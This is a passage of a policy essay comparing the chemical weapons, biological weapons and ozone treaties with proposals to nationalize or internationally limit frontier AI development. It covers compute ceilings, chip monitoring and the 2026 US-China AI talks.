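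Mahley also argued that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced reliable information, whoever owned the laboratories. Chemical weapons ingredients come from a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment, whereas almost any sizeable biology laboratory could switch to making weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, possibly tens of thousands, and the list kept changing.

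Commercial secrecy looks like the easier of the two kinds to overcome, because the chemical treaty had already dealt with a similar problem through plant agreements and limited access. The technical objection is harder to answer. James Leonard, a former American ambassador, still thought that an imperfect protocol would make the country safer, according to a summary published with Mahley's testimony, *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001). But Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have reached an impasse even if Washington had let them continue. Some governments wanted existing export controls abolished in return for accepting inspections, and the United States would never have agreed to that.

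The convention still has no inspectors. In 2022 its members set up a working group to look for ways to strengthen it, including by checking compliance, and hoped to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the ban with an AI verification system. But the group was still meeting in December 2026, when UN secretary-general António Guterres told it that the convention provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, also argues that new measures must now cover threats to farming and equipment, as well as risks that AI makes worse.

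### How DuPont came to accept a ban on its own product

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from the Sun's ultraviolet rays. The largest producer was the American company DuPont, with about a quarter of the world market. DuPont said it would stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful, but it disputed the evidence and helped lead the industry's campaign against regulation. Around 1980, when new American rules began to look unlikely, it cut back its search for substitutes.

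DuPont first changed its position in September 1986, when it came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, but DuPont also had business reasons. Environmentalists had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and American producers feared strict rules at home that, unlike a treaty, would not bind their European competitors. DuPont also said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

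In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required richer countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Developing countries got an extra ten years. Each government had to limit production and imports by its own companies, and members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty. As with the chemical weapons treaty, producers in countries that refused to join stood to lose customers.

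DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone was already thinning over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, requiring richer countries to stop almost all production by 1996.

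The prospect of selling more expensive substitutes probably helped persuade DuPont to support the Montreal Protocol, but it doesn't explain why the company still opposed a full ban on CFCs in early March 1988. Giving them up was also fairly cheap, since they made up only about 2 percent of DuPont's sales.

The protocol has no international inspectors. Governments report their own figures, which scientists can check against the amount of each gas in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, where investigators had found small factories using the gas to make foam. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

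### What ownership did and did not explain

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held the technology | Governments held the weapons; mostly private companies made the ingredients | Governments held the weapons; companies, universities and states had the laboratories | Mostly private companies, with state factories in the Soviet Union and China |
| Military value | Limited for countries with nuclear weapons | Low in American eyes, high in Soviet ones | Very little |
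| Cost to companies | Paperwork and occasional visits | Under the draft protocol, a risk to trade secrets | New products and equipment |
| Substitutes | Other weapons; companies kept their ordinary products | Other weapons | Available within a few years |
| How members check compliance | Inspections | No system | National reports and air measurements |

Private ownership both slowed and helped these agreements. Governments had to pass laws before they could bind companies, which delayed inspections of American chemical plants. But companies knew their plants well enough to suggest workable rules. Because they sold abroad, trade restrictions also gave them a reason to want their governments to join, whereas a state weapons programme has no export customers to lose.

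Ownership explains much less about whether governments agreed at all. Military secrecy narrowed the chemical inspections and helped prevent the biological ones. The companies' attitude depended mostly on what they stood to lose. Chemical companies fought a ban while some of them were making poison gas and supported one after they had stopped. DuPont gave up a product it still made, but that product was a small part of its business and the company expected to sell the replacement. Neither restriction covered the companies' main product, whereas frontier models are the main product of today's leading AI companies.

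The three treaties were chosen because they differ so much, so comparing them can't separate the effect of ownership from the effects of military value, cost and substitutes. The CFC case comes closest to a fair test, because the same treaty covered private factories in the West and state factories in the Soviet Union. Soviet negotiators won permission to count factories that were already in the country's five-year plan. Russia then missed the 1996 deadline and stopped production only in 2000, after the World Bank and foreign governments had paid for the closures. The private producers finished sooner, but the collapse of Russia's economy could explain the whole delay.

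## Must a government own AI labs before it can bargain over them?

American chemical companies did not have to admit foreign inspectors until Congress passed a law, eighteen months after the Senate approved the chemical weapons treaty. A government that already ran its country's frontier AI could order its own staff to comply without such a law. Supporters of a national AGI project also argue that rivals would rather deal with one party than with several companies that have different owners and plans.

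### One party to deal with

A single project would give a foreign government one organisation to inspect and one chain of command that could order a stop. It might also leave fewer people in a position to cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States promises to halt frontier training, and that each of four private labs independently has a 5 percent chance of secretly continuing. The chance that at least one continues is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. If a merged project also had a 5 percent chance of secretly continuing, merging the labs would cut the risk by almost three quarters.

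But the merged project's risk might well be higher than 5 percent. A regulator that catches a private lab breaking a treaty has good reason to punish it, whereas a government that ordered the breach would try to hide it. The Soviet government did this with its germ weapons programme, which it owned completely.

Two opponents of a national project, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, offer some support for the single-party argument. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants the world to halt work on superintelligence. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they call a US national project "very dangerous" and expect it to alarm other countries. But they also think that if the project combined American AI development, a later attempt to slow or stop that development "might be simplified" because there would be fewer developers to coordinate.

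This concession covers only a halt inside the United States. Barnett and Scher list as an open research question how one country's project could persuade other countries' projects to stop. A US project that alarmed China into starting its own would make it easier to halt development at home but harder to halt it abroad.

They compare four ways the world might handle advanced AI and rate the danger of each. In the table, "light-touch" means roughly today's arrangement of private labs with little regulation, and "lock-in" means something harmful, such as a worldwide dictatorship, becomes permanent.

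| Scenario | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

On these ratings, moving from private labs to a national project reduces misuse, because one guarded project leaks less to terrorists and can apply the same safeguards everywhere, but it makes war and lock-in more likely. The ratings are only the judgement of two people who already favour a halt, and the top row assumes that governments manage to agree to one. Still, a project that made bargaining easier could also make failing to reach a bargain more dangerous.

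Barnett and Scher describe how a national project might shift from racing to supporting a halt. Much of what it would do to protect its lead, such as controlling chip exports and guarding its models, would also help enforce a halt. If its leaders decided that their strategy was too dangerous, they could assign staff to develop ways to check that everyone had stopped. But the leaders would have to notice the danger first, and Barnett and Scher think racing makes problems harder to notice. The project would also need a chain of command that rewarded people for reporting problems.

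### How a treaty could bind private labs

Barnett and Scher, with two colleagues, later drafted the kind of agreement they want in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which other countries could join. Both leading countries would sit on the council that governs the agreement. Its rules apply to chips, training runs and research, so they could bind a private company as well as a state laboratory.

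The agreement would ban any new training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow, and Belfield's proposal would regulate training only from 10^26 operations. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation.

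To enforce the ceiling, governments would find the existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 perform 8 × 10^15. A training run on them would pass the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but take about four years to reach the ceiling. A small group could therefore break the monitoring rule in secret fairly easily, but would struggle to train anything above the ceiling.

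At first, inspectors would need constant physical access to the monitored chips. The coalition would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to check, with the restrictions enforced partly by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. These measures are far more intrusive than the short routine visits the chemical weapons treaty allows.

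A government that enforced all this would have decisive control of frontier AI, which is close to nationalization even if the shareholders kept their shares. But it would gain that control with the agreement rather than years before it, and the purpose would be to stop the dangerous work rather than to win a race. The timing matters a great deal for the security dilemma because China would see American officials entering the labs under rules that also applied to Chinese labs, instead of having to guess why they had gone in.

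Scher and colleagues admit that their plan has serious drawbacks. The United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A national project's ability to halt its own work would therefore be of little use without an agreement.

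Private ownership would still cause delays. Companies could challenge the limits in court or demand compensation, and Congress might take eighteen months to act, as it did over chemical inspections. That could be too long when AI is improving so quickly. But buying out several of the world's most valuable companies would also take money and probably legislation, so a government in a hurry might do better to prepare the regulatory powers in advance.

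### Who decides when the limits end

An agreement to stop work on a profitable technology also needs a way to restart that work. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a single country that wants to leave.

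This gap would be larger in an AI agreement, because many signatories would expect to resume development one day. Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions should above all reflect the real level of risk and then, in order of importance, leave countries some freedom of action, be easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties.

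The second and third of these conflict with the first. Governments can easily verify that ten years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safe. A panel of experts could judge the risk more accurately, but governments might disagree with its verdict or see it as a limit on their sovereignty.

Ownership affects this part of the bargain too. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet whatever conditions the agreement sets, whether or not that makes AI safer. If they knew the limits would expire on a set date, they could also spend the final months preparing to race. State ownership would remove the shareholders, but the national project's managers would probably also want to restart, and they would be advising the government on that decision.

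Countries could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, after four months' notice. Finke bases this figure on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, which took about four months. If a country outside the agreement started building a data centre large enough to catch up, the members would therefore have time to respond.

Nationalization makes it easier to stop training, but it might also make the agreement less stable, because training might also be easier to restart. A private company that could not train new models for several years would probably lose investors, and would lose its staff or move them to other work. A state could keep its team together on public salaries and order it back to work on the day the notice expired. Its rivals would know this and might keep their own teams ready.

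### What the US government controls already

As of late 2026, the US government has considerable influence over AI companies, but little of it would help carry out an agreement on limits. The government has explored taking equity stakes in the companies since June, and Altman suggested five percent. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed public ownership.

A small stake might even make limits less attractive to the government. If it owned five percent of the leading companies, an agreement that cut their combined value by $1 trillion would cost it $50 billion. The government would therefore have a reason to protect the companies' profits, but a stake that small would not give it the power to stop a training run.

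The government has also agreed on safety measures with AI companies but kept them confidential. These measures may well make American models safer, but they can't reassure Beijing much because it hasn't seen them. The executive order of June 2026 likewise lets companies hand over models early for classified testing, but it doesn't let officials block them.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to a national programme. Through it, the Department of Energy is combining the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data with AI, including companies' models. But its purpose is to speed up scientific research, and the companies still build their own frontier models outside it.

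The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the closest the US government has come to compelling an AI developer. In February 2026 the department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force it to. When Anthropic refused, they instead labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain, a designation meant to keep its products out of defence work, and the company went to court.

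The dispute shows that a private lab can resist the government, which supports the argument for ownership. But the department wanted Anthropic to allow more uses of its models, while an agreement to limit AI would require the government to restrict what companies do. The dispute did not show whether a company would obey an order to stop training, or whether a court would uphold such an order.

### Why people want to nationalize AI

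Most people who favour or expect nationalization have reasons other than bargaining with rivals. Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission mainly want the United States to stay ahead, so an agreement to stop racing would weaken their case. The public laboratories proposed on Schneier's website could survive such an agreement more easily, because they could still do useful work on less powerful AI.

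The objections also concern more than foreign policy. Davidson and Hadshar fear concentrated power, Cheng and Katzke fear the loss of competition, and Bostrom fears an unfair division of the benefits. A government could accept all these objections and still want more control to enforce an agreement. It would need to know which companies were training large models, inspect them, and stop a training run that broke the rules, but it could do all this without choosing the companies' products or collecting their profits. Supporters of the single-party argument are right that someone has to be able to order a stop, but a licensing law could give a regulator that power.

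### The talks of 2026

The talks between the United States and China tested how much two governments could agree on while the leading American labs were still private. At the start, they had agreed on very little. After the presidents met in Beijing in May, Trump told reporters that they had discussed possibly working together on AI guardrails, according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). When asked which guardrails, he said, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time."

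Trump seemed no keener on 24 September, during Xi's visit to Washington. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Within two days, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. CBS News reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

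*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' announcements, which differ slightly. The White House, using Trump's term "super intelligence", announced a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The difference probably has no practical effect, but the two governments will need to agree on definitions before they can limit anything.

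The governments also left open which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Still, they agreed on a way to contact each other, and neither had to take over a lab to do so.

Owning the labs might make the channel work better, because a government can warn its rival only about incidents it knows of, and a private company may hesitate to report an embarrassing failure. But a law requiring prompt reports would solve most of this problem, and a military project might hear about an incident sooner but then classify it.

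### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific countries in Shenzhen. The next day, in the interview about human involvement in military decisions, Bessent said that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions", AsiaOne reports. Neither "major" nor "involved" has a published definition, so a general who approved a list of a thousand targets chosen by AI might count as involved.

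The reports of "minimum guardrails" come from an NBC interview with Trump. He said that he and Xi thought it would be good to have at least a minimum but had not discussed what that would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). In the Chinese embassy's account of the meeting, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but the account contains no specific new rules, as News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026) notes. On this evidence, the presidents shared an interest in guardrails but had not agreed on any.

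| Announcement in 2026 | What it requires of AI companies | How each government can check the other |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits, September | Nothing | No need to check |
| Incident channel, September | No published duty to report | No published method |
| Human involvement in major military decisions, November | No published duty, since the promise concerns armed forces | No published method |
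| "Minimum guardrails", November | Undefined | Undefined |

The promise about military decisions somewhat supports the single-party argument. It is the most specific restriction of the year, and it covers armed forces that both governments already command, so neither president had to consult a company before making it. But full state control didn't make the promise any easier to check, and it may have been easy to make only because it required so little.

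Nothing in the table requires a company to limit the models it trains, so the talks did not test an agreement on such limits. They do suggest that private ownership of the labs was not the main obstacle to one. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). News Made Clear reports that he also told an interviewer he would not veto reasonable safeguards at home but objected to any that would destroy trillions of dollars in value. A president with that view would have had little use for the power to stop a lab. Nationalization would give the government that power, but the government would also bear the financial loss from using it.

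On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese customers had been able to rent computing power. They show how much Washington can demand of a private company, such as Nvidia, without owning it. Bessent said that the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese customers could buy under licence.

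The same rules may have made a wider deal harder. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts say the new chip limits will test the improvement in relations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the presidents held hands and briefly hugged but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. China is unlikely to let inspectors count its chips while it suspects that Washington would use the results to find and close gaps in US export controls. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

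The talks provide even less evidence about joint control, which neither government proposed. Ownership might matter more for joint control, because a government can't easily give another state a share in something that belongs to private investors. It could still let foreign governments buy shares, as Bostrom suggests, or require companies to sell shares to them. But if China wanted a say in which models the companies trained, Washington would need much more control over the companies than it has now.

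### Britain's proposed compact

Britain hopes to widen the talks to other countries. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced on 30 November that Andy Burnham wants nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and plans to use that role to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

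Britain can propose an international compact on AI without owning a frontier lab. Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent company is American, and even a British takeover could not put most of the leading developers under one government. The United States and China would have to bring in their own companies, and Trump has just said he opposes global rules. A compact that set out only principles might avoid his objection, but it would bind its members only loosely.

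The compact's independent checks could be more demanding. If G20 governments required their companies to let outsiders test powerful models, and agreed to hold back any that failed, the compact would become an agreement limiting private labs. Britain may not be ready for that. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Britain could therefore end up asking other countries to accept checks that its own law did not yet require.
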